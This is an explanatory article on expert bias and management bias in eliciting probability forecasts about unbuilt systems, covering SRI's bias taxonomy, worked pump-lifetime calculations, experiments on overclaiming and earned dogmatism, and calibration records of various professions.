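# Expert bias and management bias in judgements about future systems

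## What are expert bias and management bias?

Expert bias and management bias are two errors that even knowledgeable forecasters can make. Expert bias is the overconfidence of people who feel they ought to know the answer because others regard them as experts. An engineer with this bias gives a range that is too narrow. Management bias is answering with the goal one intends to meet instead of the result one has reason to expect, as when a project manager is asked for the likely delivery date and gives the one in the contract. Both terms are used in expert elicitation, the structured questioning of experts to obtain their judgements as probabilities. The biases matter most for systems that do not exist yet, because it may be years before anyone can check the answer.

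### Why unbuilt systems need judgement

Reliability is a good example of the difficulty. To engineers, it means a system's capacity to do its job for a set length of time in specified conditions. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, point out that nobody can measure it properly until the system is in use, but designers need the figure much earlier, while they can still change the design. They describe a finished system's reliability as what the design makes possible, minus what manufacturing errors, users and poor maintenance take away, plus what later modifications restore. During design, only the first part exists, and only in draft. The rest depends on future events and decisions, so prototype tests provide only some of the information needed to estimate reliability.

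Cost forecasts have a similar problem, which Brown (2019) describes for US defence projects in *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating*. The Defense Department's cost database mainly covers the largest programmes, those with a development budget above $480 million or a procurement budget above $2.79 billion, so an analyst estimating the cost of a small modification may find little relevant data. A change of technology can also make good records misleading. Formal cost models still require judgement, because somebody has to estimate their inputs, such as the number of lines of code in an unwritten program. Brown also cites a review of 16 studies of software costs, ten of which found that experts' estimates were more accurate on average than the models'.

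Bedford and colleagues report, from experimental psychology, that simply asking experts for probabilities and writing down their answers does not yield accurate probabilities, which is why elicitation procedures exist.

### Distributions, intervals and surprises

A single estimate, such as "about 1,000 hours", doesn't show how far wrong the forecaster thinks it might be, but a probability distribution does. In its cumulative form, the distribution gives the probability that the true value will be at or below each possible value. For example, a curve in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives a probability of 0.65 that demand for a machine will be 35,000 units or fewer. The median is the value at which this probability reaches 0.5, so the forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to lie above or below it. An 80% interval is a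 range that the forecaster believes has an 80% chance of containing the true value, normally with a 10% chance that the value lies below the range and a 10% chance that it lies above.

A density curve shows the same information. The area under the curve between two points is the probability that the true value lies between them. The more confident the forecast, the taller and narrower the hump.

None of this works unless the quantity has an exact meaning. Staël von Holstein and Matheson check this by imagining a clairvoyant, who should be able to give the value as a single number without asking what the question means. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails this test, but the closing price of 10,000 bushels of durum wheat on a named day at a named exchange passes. "When will the system be ready?" fails badly because people can take it as a question about either the plan or the outcome.

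In this tradition a probability expresses a state of information, so two people who know different things can give different probabilities without either being mistaken. This makes a single forecast hard to fault. If an expert gives 800 to 1,200 hours as an 80% interval and the system lasts 1,300, that may be the one case in five that the expert allowed for. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, can only be judged over many forecasts. The surprise rate is the share of true values that fall outside the stated intervals, and for well-calibrated 80% intervals it is about 20%. A rate well above that is a sign of overconfidence, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in an appendix to the manual, put the usual rate at about 50%.

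A worked case shows how much a narrow range can distort. Suppose an expert forecasts the lifetime of a new pump and gives 950 to 1,050 hours as an 80% interval. Suppose too that the expert's evidence, honestly weighed, supports only 800 to 1,200 hours, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 1,000. In a normal distribution the 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the centre, so the evidence implies a standard deviation of

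$$\sigma = \frac{200}{1.28} \approx 156 \text{ hours}.$$

The expert's limits are only 50 hours from the centre, or 0.32 standard deviations, and a normal variable lands that close to its centre about 25% of the time:

$$P(950 \le X \le 1050) = 2\,\Phi(0.32) - 1 \approx 0.25,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The expert has claimed four chances in five and has one in four. Over many forecasts of this kind the surprise rate would be 75%.

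For decisions about safety or spare parts, the tails of the distribution may matter more than the middle. Based on the evidence, the pump has a 10% chance of failing before 800 hours. An analyst who accepts the expert's narrow range and fits a normal curve to it would calculate that chance as about one in seven million.

### How SRI classified the biases

Much of the vocabulary for these errors goes back to the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), later SRI International. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how the group's trained interviewers used a structured conversation to elicit a probability distribution from an expert. The 1978 manual, written by SRI for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is a longer guide for the interviewers. Kahneman and Tversky advised the group, and most of the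 manual's chapter on bias is based on their work.

Staël von Holstein and Matheson define a bias as a discrepancy, conscious or not, between a person's response and an accurate description of what that person knows. A wrong forecast is therefore unbiased if an engineer had poor data and reported it faithfully, but an engineer who shades the answer is biased even if it happens to be right. This definition seems right for expert bias and management bias, where the complaint is that people know better than they say. It is awkward to apply, though, because nobody can directly observe what a person knows. Staël von Holstein and Matheson admit that it is difficult to call any particular probability distribution too narrow. They base their case on long experience that true values land in the tails, or beyond them, much more often than they should.

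They then sort biases in two ways, one of which is by their effect on the distribution. A displacement bias moves the whole distribution up or down. A variability bias changes its shape, most often by making it too narrow, which they call a central bias.

Biases also differ in their source. Motivational biases are adjustments that people make, knowingly or not, because of the rewards they see in different answers. Cognitive biases arise from how people process information, and they remain even when people answer honestly. The manual compares cognitive biases to errors in judging distance. People unknowingly use haze as a cue, so they overestimate distances on murky days and underestimate them on clear ones, although they have nothing to gain from either error.

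The two sortings are independent, so either kind of source can produce either kind of effect. A project manager who overstates the performance of a new project to keep its funding displaces the distribution for a motive. Displacement can also be cognitive. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor who admires a manuscript predicts that its sales will match those of the firm's best-sellers. The editor sincerely mistakes an impression of the book for a forecast and gives too little weight to how books of that type usually sell. Narrow ranges can have cognitive causes as well. Forecasters tend to start with a best guess and move too little away from it when they set the limits, and they tend to assume, without saying so, that there will be no war, strike or drastic change in the market.

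The remaining combination is a narrow range with a motive behind it. Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe expert bias of this kind without using the term. A person may suppress real doubts because they feel that someone in their position should know what will happen in their field.

### The resident expert and the managers

The manual includes sample replies to teach interviewers to recognize motivational bias. In one, the interviewer asks whether an expert feels able to provide information about the field lifetime of a new weapon system. The expert says yes, explaining that after a year spent exclusively on testing the prototype, they have become "the resident expert" and can probably estimate the lifetime to within plus or minus 5%. Staël von Holstein and Matheson comment that the speaker may associate a narrow range with being an expert.

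The expert's year of testing is real evidence, and it might well justify a tight range for how long the prototype lasts on a test stand. But the question was about lifetime in the field, which also depends on how the factory builds the system, how soldiers handle it and how well crews maintain it. The expert learns much less about those from a year with the prototype. Even so, a range that is too narrow counts as expert bias only if the expert's standing is the reason it is narrow. In that case, the same person with the same test results, but without the reputation, would have offered a wider range. A sample reply can illustrate this claim, but it cannot show that the effect happens, or how often.

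The managers in the manual fit management bias less well. One tells the interviewer that past cost forecasts were always deliberately higher than actual costs, because coming in under budget is "good at review and promotion time". A sales manager forecasts low because others may treat the forecast as a commitment, and sales that exceed it will look good. A third person expects to lead a new weapon programme and hopes to be promoted a couple of grades as a result, which is a reason to favour whatever cost estimate keeps the programme going.

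Each of them has a motive to shift the distribution, but none reports a goal as a forecast. The first two expect their forecast to become a target, so they choose one they can easily beat. With management bias, the target already exists and people give it as their forecast. In all these cases, one number has to serve as both a prediction and a promise, which is why the manual tells interviewers to explain that a probability distribution doesn't commit anyone to anything.

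The pump can illustrate management bias too. Suppose the contract requires 1,200 hours, and the manager gives 1,200 as the median lifetime, although on the evidence the pump has only a 10% chance of lasting that long. Suppose also that the manager's 80% interval has the proper width but is centred on the target, running from 1,000 to 1,400 hours. The true lifetime will fall inside it about 49% of the time, and nearly all the misses will be below 1,000 hours. The overconfident expert's misses are evenly split, with about 37% of lifetimes below the 950-hour limit and about 37% above the 1,050-hour one. Given a long enough record, an analyst could tell these patterns apart. The two biases can also occur together. A range of 1,150 to 1,250 hours, which is both too narrow and centred on the target, has about an 11% chance of containing the true lifetime.

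The causes are harder to tell apart, because each bias resembles a cognitive error. A forecaster who adjusts too little from a best guess gives ranges as narrow as the resident expert's, even with no reputation at stake. Management bias resembles what Kahneman and Tversky call planning bias, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost. They accept that motives sometimes explain this, but say that it persists when people have no apparent reason to underestimate. Their example is a building that will be finished on time only if there are no delivery problems, strikes or bad weather. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the planner ignores all of them. But if ten independent disturbances each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 40%. A planner who reasons this way may sincerely give the planned date as the expected date.

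The numbers alone are not enough to tell which it was. To find out, someone would have to change the title, the target or the reward while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the answer changed.

### Where the names come from

Later accounts of the SRI interview describe expert bias and management bias as examples of motivational bias. Expert bias is becoming overconfident merely because one has been labelled an "expert". Management bias is offering goals in place of judgement, as when a designer declares that the product will have no weaknesses left by the time it reaches manufacture. These accounts treat both as part of the SRI method, but Staël von Holstein and Matheson's earlier discussion of motivational bias uses neither term.

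It has not been established who coined the names. One candidate is Miley Merkhofer, who managed decision analysis research at SRI from 1975 to 1983 and published an extended version of the interview in 1987, but this is a guess based on the dates and the affiliation. The names could equally have started in SRI's teaching or consulting work and reached print later.

The idea behind management bias seems to be older than the manual. The blog Isegoria quotes a passage from *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a 1950s RAND Corporation text by Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, in which a traveller asks a porter what his average tip is. The porter says two dollars, receives two dollars, and remarks that this is the first time anybody has come up to his average. According to the passage, most estimates of average performance, whether of equipment, soldiers or organisations, are likewise "goals, often idealized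 and optimistic goals, rather than sober predictions". The passage is closer to management bias than anything the manual's managers say, though there is no evidence that the later name derives from it.

Usage still varies, which can mislead readers. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, uses "expert bias" in its guidance for the errors of experts in general, and calls it the major pitfall of elicitation. Brown likewise uses "expert biases" as a heading for everything from motivational bias to anchoring. Neither uses the phrase to mean overconfidence that comes from a person's standing. PBL does recognise that pattern, but it classes the wish to hide uncertainty in order to appear knowledgeable or authoritative as motivational bias, and overconfidence itself as cognitive bias.

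Definitions of motivational bias differ too, and some leave out expert bias. Bedford and colleagues define it as an expert having an interest in a particular value of the quantity. That covers a manager with a target of 1,200 hours, but not obviously the resident expert, who may not care whether the answer is 900 or 1,100 hours as long as the range is narrow. Brown's definition, a desire to influence the decision to one's own benefit, has the same gap. SRI's definition refers to rewards for different responses, which is broad enough to cover both biases because looking knowledgeable is a reward.

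GAO's *Data Bias*, guidance on cost estimates from the US Government Accountability Office, defines motivational bias even more narrowly, as bias that arises when interviewees feel threatened if they give their true thoughts about a programme, typically because they fear punishment by someone in authority. It also lists "pressure from management" as a source of bias, which is easy to confuse with management bias. Such pressure may well lead people to repeat the target, but management bias can occur without it. For example, the head of a company, with no superior to fear, can still respond to a question about the likely launch date with the date the company is working towards.

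## Does being called an expert make people more confident?

The resident expert in the SRI manual had both a year of test results and a reputation, and either could explain the narrow range. Comparing experts with novices can't separate the effects of knowledge and reputation, because experts have more of both. In *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, for example, experts put their knowledge of their discipline at 26% on average and novices put theirs at 16%, but experts do know more, so the whole gap could be accurate. Research on political experts has a similar difficulty. Ottati, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition*, note that researchers usually define these experts by what they know, and that this approach has produced mixed evidence on whether experts are more open-minded.

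To isolate the effect of reputation, an experimenter has to assign it at random. Suppose forty pump engineers study the same test results. The experimenter introduces half of them to an interviewer as the company's authority on pump lifetimes and the other half as colleagues giving a second opinion, then asks everyone for an 80% interval. Random assignment makes the two groups equally knowledgeable on average, so if the "authorities" give narrower ranges, the title is the cause. If their surprise rate is also above 20%, the title has made them overconfident.

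*Perceived Expertise and Its Effect on Confidence* (Trafimow and Sniezek, 1994) directly examined the link between feeling like an expert and being confident. Much of the later work instead measured behaviour close to confidence, such as claiming to know invented facts or being unwilling to hear other views. How relevant those results are to expert bias depends on how being called an expert might make people more confident.

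### How a title could raise confidence

One possibility is that experts feel obliged to give an answer. A project team that calls in a pump specialist expects a number, and "I don't know" sounds like a failure to do the job. The specialist may privately believe in a wide range but state a narrow one, because specialists are expected to sound precise.

Listeners may also reward precision. If clients hire the consultant who gives the narrowest range, consultants will learn to give narrow ranges. Even if none of them changes their ranges, those who were already overconfident will get more of the work. An organisation could therefore end up with overconfident experts even if being called an expert made nobody more confident.

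The remaining explanation is that the added confidence is sincere. Nobody can search their whole memory before answering a question, so people may estimate what they know about it from how knowledgeable they feel about the subject in general. Being called an expert strengthens that feeling and so raises their estimate.

These explanations predict different behaviour. Experts who are playing a role or pleasing an audience should express less confidence when they answer anonymously or when a wrong answer loses them money. Experts who have sincerely misjudged their own knowledge should give the same narrow range in private. Under SRI's definitions, this last case is a cognitive bias, since the person is answering honestly. This is a problem for the accounts that list expert bias as motivational, because the term refers to confidence that comes from a person's standing, whether or not the person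 believes the answer.

### Claims to know things that do not exist

The best evidence for the sincere explanation comes from experiments on overclaiming, which means claiming to know about things that don't exist. These experiments avoid the usual problem of working out what participants really know. Nobody can know anything about an invented term, so every claim to know about one is a mistake.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) began by asking 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 specific terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. Twelve terms were real, such as inflation and home equity. The researchers had made up the other three, which were pre-rated stocks, fixed-rate deduction and annualized credit. The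 more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

On its own this is only a correlation, and it might arise because boastful people rate themselves highly on everything, real or not. But Atir and her co-authors also found that people who rated their knowledge of biology highly overclaimed in biology in particular, which general boastfulness wouldn't explain. They then warned 49 participants that some terms on the list would be fictitious. This should make people who only want to look knowledgeable more careful, since claiming to know a fake term would be embarrassing. The self-described experts still claimed more familiarity with invented terms such as "meta-toxins". The researchers concluded that the wish to impress did not explain the link, which seems reasonable, although a warning is a weaker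 test than a penalty for being wrong.

Only the researchers' last study changed how expert people felt. They randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous US cities, a difficult quiz about very obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher than the other two groups did. They were also more likely to claim knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. All three groups recognised real places such as Philadelphia.

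The group without a quiz matters because a hard test can change people's opinion of themselves more than an easy one. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports an experiment with about 200 people, in which those who took an easy general knowledge test raised their ratings of their own knowledge a little, and those who took a hard one lowered theirs a lot. (Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation an effect accounts for, was 0.03 for the rise and 0.20 for the fall.) A study that compares only an easy quiz with a hard one may therefore be measuring mostly the loss of confidence after the hard quiz. Atir and her co-authors could rule this out because their easy-quiz group overclaimed more than people who had taken no quiz.

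It is easy to see how an honest person could make this mistake. Suppose someone feels a faint sense of recognition for 60% of the places they have heard of and for 20% of those they haven't. If they expect to have heard of half the places on a list, then a faint sense of recognition should make them 75% sure that they know the place:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75.$$

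If an easy quiz has persuaded them that they know 80% of such places, the same faint feeling now makes them 92% sure. Their memory hasn't changed. Their only error was to forget how easy the quiz was when they judged how much they know, and they reasoned correctly from that judgement.

An engineer asked how often maintenance crews will skip a pump inspection may have only a vague impression to go on, but a general sense of knowing about pumps could make that impression feel like knowledge. It may take very little to create that sense. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people with no pilot training became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a three-minute video of a pilot doing it.

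The geography quiz differs from expert bias in two ways. First, nobody called the participants experts. They got a high score and judged their expertise for themselves, so the experiment is about feeling expert, and a title would have to produce that feeling to have the same effect. A promotion or an invitation to advise a panel plausibly does, but a person can also hold a title and feel like a fraud.

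Second, claiming to have heard of a town is different from giving a range that is too narrow. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and raises the possibility that the two are distinct but have a common cause, such as a feeling of knowledge. If so, an easy quiz should narrow people's ranges as well as make them overclaim. This is a good guess, but the geography experiment did not test it.

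Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic were less likely to overclaim in it. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most among people who considered themselves experts, who were otherwise the most prone to it. Atir and her co-authors call the protection modest. For a working engineer, who both feels expert and is one, the net effect could go either way, because feeling expert raises overclaiming and knowledge lowers it.

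### Permission to stop listening

Being called an expert may also change what people think they are entitled to do. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that social norms allow experts to be dogmatic, on the grounds that they have already thought the matter through. They predicted that people who come to feel like experts would therefore become more closed-minded. They called this the earned dogmatism effect and reported that six experiments confirmed it.

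Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes an experiment that tested whether people find closed-mindedness more acceptable in experts. In it, 34 people recruited online read about a man named Jason who had lost patience with political opinions he disagreed with. Half read that Jason was an expert in politics, and half that he knew very little about it. Those who thought he was an expert found his attitude more acceptable. In another experiment, 50 people took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test and then said how far they agreed with statements such as "I have no patience for arguments I disagree with". Those who had taken the easy test described themselves as less open-minded.

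Calin-Jageman (2018), in *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)*, found that the effect occurred with only some of the ways of manipulating expertise. Either some of the procedures didn't make people feel expert, or feeling expert isn't enough to close people's minds and the effect depends on something more specific about the situation.

The six original experiments were also small, with 272 participants in total, or about 45 each, according to Quartz's *Science says those who think they are experts are more likely to be closed minded*. If the 50 people in the quiz experiment were split evenly into two groups, the true difference between the groups had to be about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even if each of the six experiments had an 80% chance of success, all six would succeed only about a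 quarter of the time. In *Science AMA Series* (2015), a question session on Reddit, Ottati's co-author Erika Price recalled that he took the first result for a fluke and believed in the effect only after four or five studies.

Another weakness of the 50-person experiment is that it had no group without a test. In a radio interview carried by WVAS (2015), Ottati described the comparison as one between people who had just succeeded and people who had just failed. Since a hard test lowers people's opinion of their knowledge more than an easy one raises it, the difference may come from failure making people more open-minded, with success having little effect. Price suggested on Reddit that the effect could be described in reverse, as something like "humbled ignorance". *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) provides some independent support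 for this reversed version. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make experts more modest, but it is not evidence that calling people experts makes them less modest.

Popular accounts made the results sound closer to expert bias than they were. In the WVAS interview, the presenter suggested that people who felt expert were less likely to say "I don't know", and the reporter agreed. That is almost exactly the behaviour that worried the SRI interviewers, but the studies didn't measure it. They used a questionnaire that asked people whether they agreed with statements, such as one about their patience for other people's arguments. When a Reddit user asked why the studies hadn't measured behaviour, Price replied that the team's own questionnaire was quick and predicted related outcomes, and that behavioural measures were much harder to get right.

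Closed-minded people may not be more confident than others. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, people did a decision task and could seek more information before answering. In two samples, the more dogmatic participants sought slightly less information but were no more confident in their decisions. Dogmatism explained only about 1 to 2% of the variation in information seeking. However, *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* cites earlier work in which dogmatic people did express more confidence.

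A closed mind could still harm a forecast indirectly. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) write in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* that forecasting errors often come from a failure to collect and consider enough relevant information. An engineer who stops asking field crews about maintenance won't hear the stories that would have widened the forecast range. The range would then accurately reflect the engineer's evidence, but there would be too little of it. By SRI's definition that isn't a bias, although the decision-maker would be no better off than with a biased range.

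None of this quite tests the idea that being in the role of expert puts people under pressure to answer. Ottati and his co-authors studied permission to ignore others, and a person can have that permission without feeling any pressure to produce a number. Of the three explanations, pressure to answer has the least experimental support here, even though it is closest to SRI's description of expert bias.

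### What listeners reward

There is better evidence that audiences like confidence. Yaniv and Foster (1995) argued that people judge an estimate by how informative it is as well as whether it is right. An estimate that a pump will last between 50 and 5,000 hours is almost certainly right, but it is useless to someone deciding how many spares to order. In their studies, people often preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a wide one that included it. Price and Stone (2004) similarly found that people preferred a financial adviser who gave extreme probabilities to a more moderate one who was better calibrated.

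Sah and colleagues (2013) observe that it could be rational to trust confident advisers, because in many earlier studies, where advisers expressed their natural confidence, the confident ones were often more accurate. Someone who knows about pumps can give a narrower range than someone who doesn't. This becomes a problem when advisers realise they can give a narrow range without knowing enough to justify it.

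*Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) quotes New Scientist's account of a laboratory experiment by Don Moore, then at Carnegie Mellon University. Volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more and more precise as the game went on, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. In the later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this.

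Moore also ran a version in which each buyer decided whether to buy from a single adviser, and the escalation disappeared. Competition therefore seems to have driven it. In engineering, consultants bidding for a contract are in much the same position as the four advisers, but a company's only pump specialist is closer to the single adviser and has less to gain from sounding surer than a rival. Moore's result is thus weaker evidence for expert bias in the resident expert than it first appears, because that expert had no competitor in the room.

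The problem is probably worse for forecasts of unbuilt systems, because the outcomes arrive so late. Two advisers might have the same evidence about the pump in the earlier example, but one gives the honest range of 800 to 1,200 hours and the other gives 950 to 1,050. Over eight similar pumps, the honest adviser would be right about six times on average and the other about twice, so a buyer who saw all eight results would have good reason to switch to the honest one. But if the first pump won't wear out for years, the buyer has to choose on the width of the ranges alone. The overconfident adviser gets the contract, and both advisers have moved on before anyone can compile a record of their errors.

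Some audiences respond differently from Moore's buyers. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation was very certain. Reflective listeners seem to reason that a real expert would know how uncertain the matter is, which is a promising attitude for a review board assessing a new design. Culture may also matter, since Japanese participants in the experiments in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* did not respond to a speaker's confidence.

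Audience effects also don't show what the expert privately believes. Moore's advisers could have exaggerated their confidence on purpose, or they could have convinced themselves it was justified. An interviewer can't tell which happened from the market price of advice.

### From quizzes to working engineers

Most of the experiments that raised or lowered people's sense of expertise used a short quiz and measured the result in the same session. An engineer's sense of expertise has built up over years of real successes and failures, so another compliment may add little to it. But a reputation as an expert that lasts for years has much longer to affect how someone talks, and colleagues, clients and employers keep reinforcing it. It is hard to say which of these matters more.

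The overclaiming results seem the most likely to carry over to unbuilt systems, because questions about these systems can cover more than the expert knows. As with the resident expert's weapon system, an estimate of a pump's field lifetime has to cover manufacture and maintenance as well as design, and an expert who feels knowledgeable about pumps in general will feel knowledgeable about all of it. Knowledge gives some protection against overclaiming, but presumably least on the parts of the question the expert knows least about. The Psychologist's account of the 2015 experiments likewise notes that experts can struggle to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge.

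Engineers also have reasons to be careful that quiz-takers lack. Nobody suffers if a volunteer claims to have heard of Cashmere, Oregon, but an engineer who overstates the life of a pump may have to explain the failure. That prospect should restrain people who exaggerate knowingly. It would do less to restrain those who believe their own ranges, unless it makes them look harder at the evidence. In a later paper, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning propose that how much people overclaim depends on the information around them, according to a summary by OBHDP (2025), the journal that published it.

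Workplaces add influences that are absent from quizzes. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a paper on expert leaders, cites research showing that feeling powerful made people more confident in their own judgements, and other research showing that experts gave too much weight to their own opinions and too little to other people's. A senior engineer usually has power as well as knowledge and a title, so any of these could explain a narrow range. The paper also notes that experts would rather bet on their own knowledge than on a chance event they consider equally likely. This preference need not be overconfidence, because the expert assigns the same probability to both.

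Professional norms probably differ as well. In the comparison of experts and novices across four disciplines, physicists rated their own knowledge of their field at 13% on average, while historians rated theirs at 26% and psychologists at 29%. Physics may have more left to know, or physicists may find it more acceptable to admit ignorance. Price thought that changing the norm within a field could weaken the earned dogmatism effect, though she found it hard to think of a field where being an expert didn't bring status and confidence. If she is right, an effect measured in online volunteers could be larger or smaller among reliability engineers, whose job is to think about how things fail.

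It therefore seems likely that feeling expert makes engineers claim somewhat more than they know, and that competing for clients makes them sound even more certain. Nobody knows how much either effect narrows an 80% interval, so an analyst who widened every senior engineer's range by a fixed percentage would have no basis for the number. The experiment with the pump engineers could provide one. It would add little work to interviews that are already taking place, because only the introduction has to change, but forty engineers would be too few. With twenty in each group, the experimenter would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability would take about 64 engineers in each group.

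## Are experts better calibrated than other people?

Experts are usually no better calibrated than other people, although a few professions are very well calibrated. In an appendix to Staël von Holstein and Matheson's manual, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "experts and laymen alike" were considerably overconfident, with the true value typically falling outside their 80% intervals about 50% of the time. Researchers have since compared experts' intervals with the true values in many fields, and the results vary widely.

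### Surprise rates in different professions

In *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (1992), Winkler, Hora and Baca reviewed these records for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expected to rely on expert judgement about a proposed repository for radioactive waste. The table shows some of the results they collected, with a group of students for comparison. Participants in different studies gave intervals at different confidence levels, so the expected surprise rate differs from row to row.

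| Who gave the intervals | What they estimated | Expected surprise rate | Observed surprise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate business students | General knowledge quantities | 2% | 46% |
| Geotechnical engineers | Extra fill an embankment could bear | 5% | 57% |
| Space experts | Reliability of space systems | 10% | 44% |
| Atmospheric scientists | Results of dispersion experiments | 10% | 37% |
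| Physicists | Speed of light | 2% | 11% |
| Auditors | Account balances | 2% | 7% |
| Weather forecasters | Daily high and low temperatures | 25% | 21% |
| Weather forecasters | Temperature and rain up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% |

The engineers' task was the most like forecasting an unbuilt system. In this study, by Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), seven experts estimated how much more fill a highway embankment under construction in tidal marshes north of Boston could take before its clay foundation gave way. They had geological data, the results of test drilling and measurements from part of the filling. The answer was 18.7 feet, which was outside four of the experts' seven 95% intervals. This is a poor result, but it isn't seven separate tests, because all the experts used the same data about the same clay and one unusual feature of the site could have misled several of them.

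Cooke (1991) asked ten of the space experts for 90% intervals on eight reliability figures that he knew and they did not, and 35 of the 80 intervals missed the true value. Eleven specialists in atmospheric dispersion did only slightly better on 36 experimental results each. But a profession's average can hide large differences between its members. Winkler and colleagues attribute much of the poor calibration in the atmospheric study to a few grossly overconfident scientists, and three of the four experts who answered questions about deposition (how airborne material settles) were well calibrated.

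Physicists usually report a margin of error with each measurement, so their record goes back much further. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared published values of physical constants with the values accepted later. They converted each reported error to 50% and 98% intervals by assuming a normal distribution. In one series of 27 values, apparently those for the speed of light from 1875 to 1958, the later accepted value fell inside 11 of the 50% intervals and outside three of the 98% intervals. For the other constants, the share of 98% intervals that missed the accepted value ranged from zero to 29%. These physicists had not been asked for 98% intervals, and some may have meant their margins to cover only the errors they knew how to estimate. Even so, anyone who took the margins at face value would have been surprised too often.

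Experts can also estimate an average fairly well but misjudge the spread. Mosleh and colleagues (1987) compared experts' estimates of repair times at nuclear plants with the plants' records. The experts' average was within a factor of four of the recorded one in 11 of 12 cases and too long in nine, which suggests caution. But they underestimated how much repair times varied between plants or components. In SRI's terms, their distributions had a slight upward displacement and a central bias.

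These surprise rates are hard to compare across professions because people take little notice of the confidence level they are asked for. Alpert and Raiffa asked some business students for 98% intervals and others for 99.8% intervals, which should have been much wider. The surprise rates were 46% and 40%. A group that gave values it would find "astonishingly" high or low still had a surprise rate of 38%. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a review chapter, reports the same tendency in other research and concludes that overconfidence is severe for 90% intervals but much milder for 50% ones. A study that asks for very wide intervals will therefore make any profession look worse.

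That makes the auditors' surprise rate of 7% on 98% intervals more impressive. Their 50% intervals were, if anything, too wide, since they contained the true value 64% of the time. However, the experimenters had trained the auditors in probability distributions and let them revise their answers, so their good calibration may not be due to their knowledge of auditing.

Overconfidence also tends to grow as questions get harder. In a study by Staël von Holstein (1972), 72 people spent ten sessions forecasting the prices of twelve shares two weeks ahead by dividing their probability among five ranges. Statisticians did best, students came second, and employees of a Stockholm bank's stocks and bonds department came last by a wide margin. All but three of the 72 would have scored better by giving every range the same probability. The bankers seem to have forecast as if their knowledge were useful,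 though it may have helped little because share prices are so hard to predict.

### Better centred but narrower

Most of these studies had no novices answering the same questions, so they cannot show what difference expertise made. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts and novices directly by giving 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half were about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The professionals were older and more often male than the students, which might make one group more overconfident overall but wouldn't easily explain why each group did better on its own subject.

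Each participant gave 40 intervals at 90% confidence, after a reminder that about four should miss the true value. On questions that asked for a percentage, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, the hit rate (the share of intervals that contain the true value) was 44% for experts and 41% for novices, a difference small enough to be chance.

The hit rates were similar despite two differences. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which should have given them more hits. But their intervals were also narrower, which lost them about as many hits as they had gained.

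A simple model shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose that the centres of a forecaster's intervals miss the truth by amounts that follow a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation *s*, and that every interval extends a distance *h* to each side of its centre. The chance of a hit is then

$$P(\text{hit}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{s}\right) - 1.$$

The hit rate depends only on the ratio of *h* to *s*. If a novice's estimates of pump lifetimes have an *s* of 300 hours and the novice allows 174 hours on each side, the hit rate is 44%. An expert who knows twice as much, so that *s* is 150 hours, might allow 87 hours and have the same hit rate. To be right 90% of the time, the expert would need to allow 247 hours on each side and the novice 493. The expert could therefore have given a well-calibrated interval half as wide as the novice's, but instead used all the extra knowledge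 to narrow an overconfident one.

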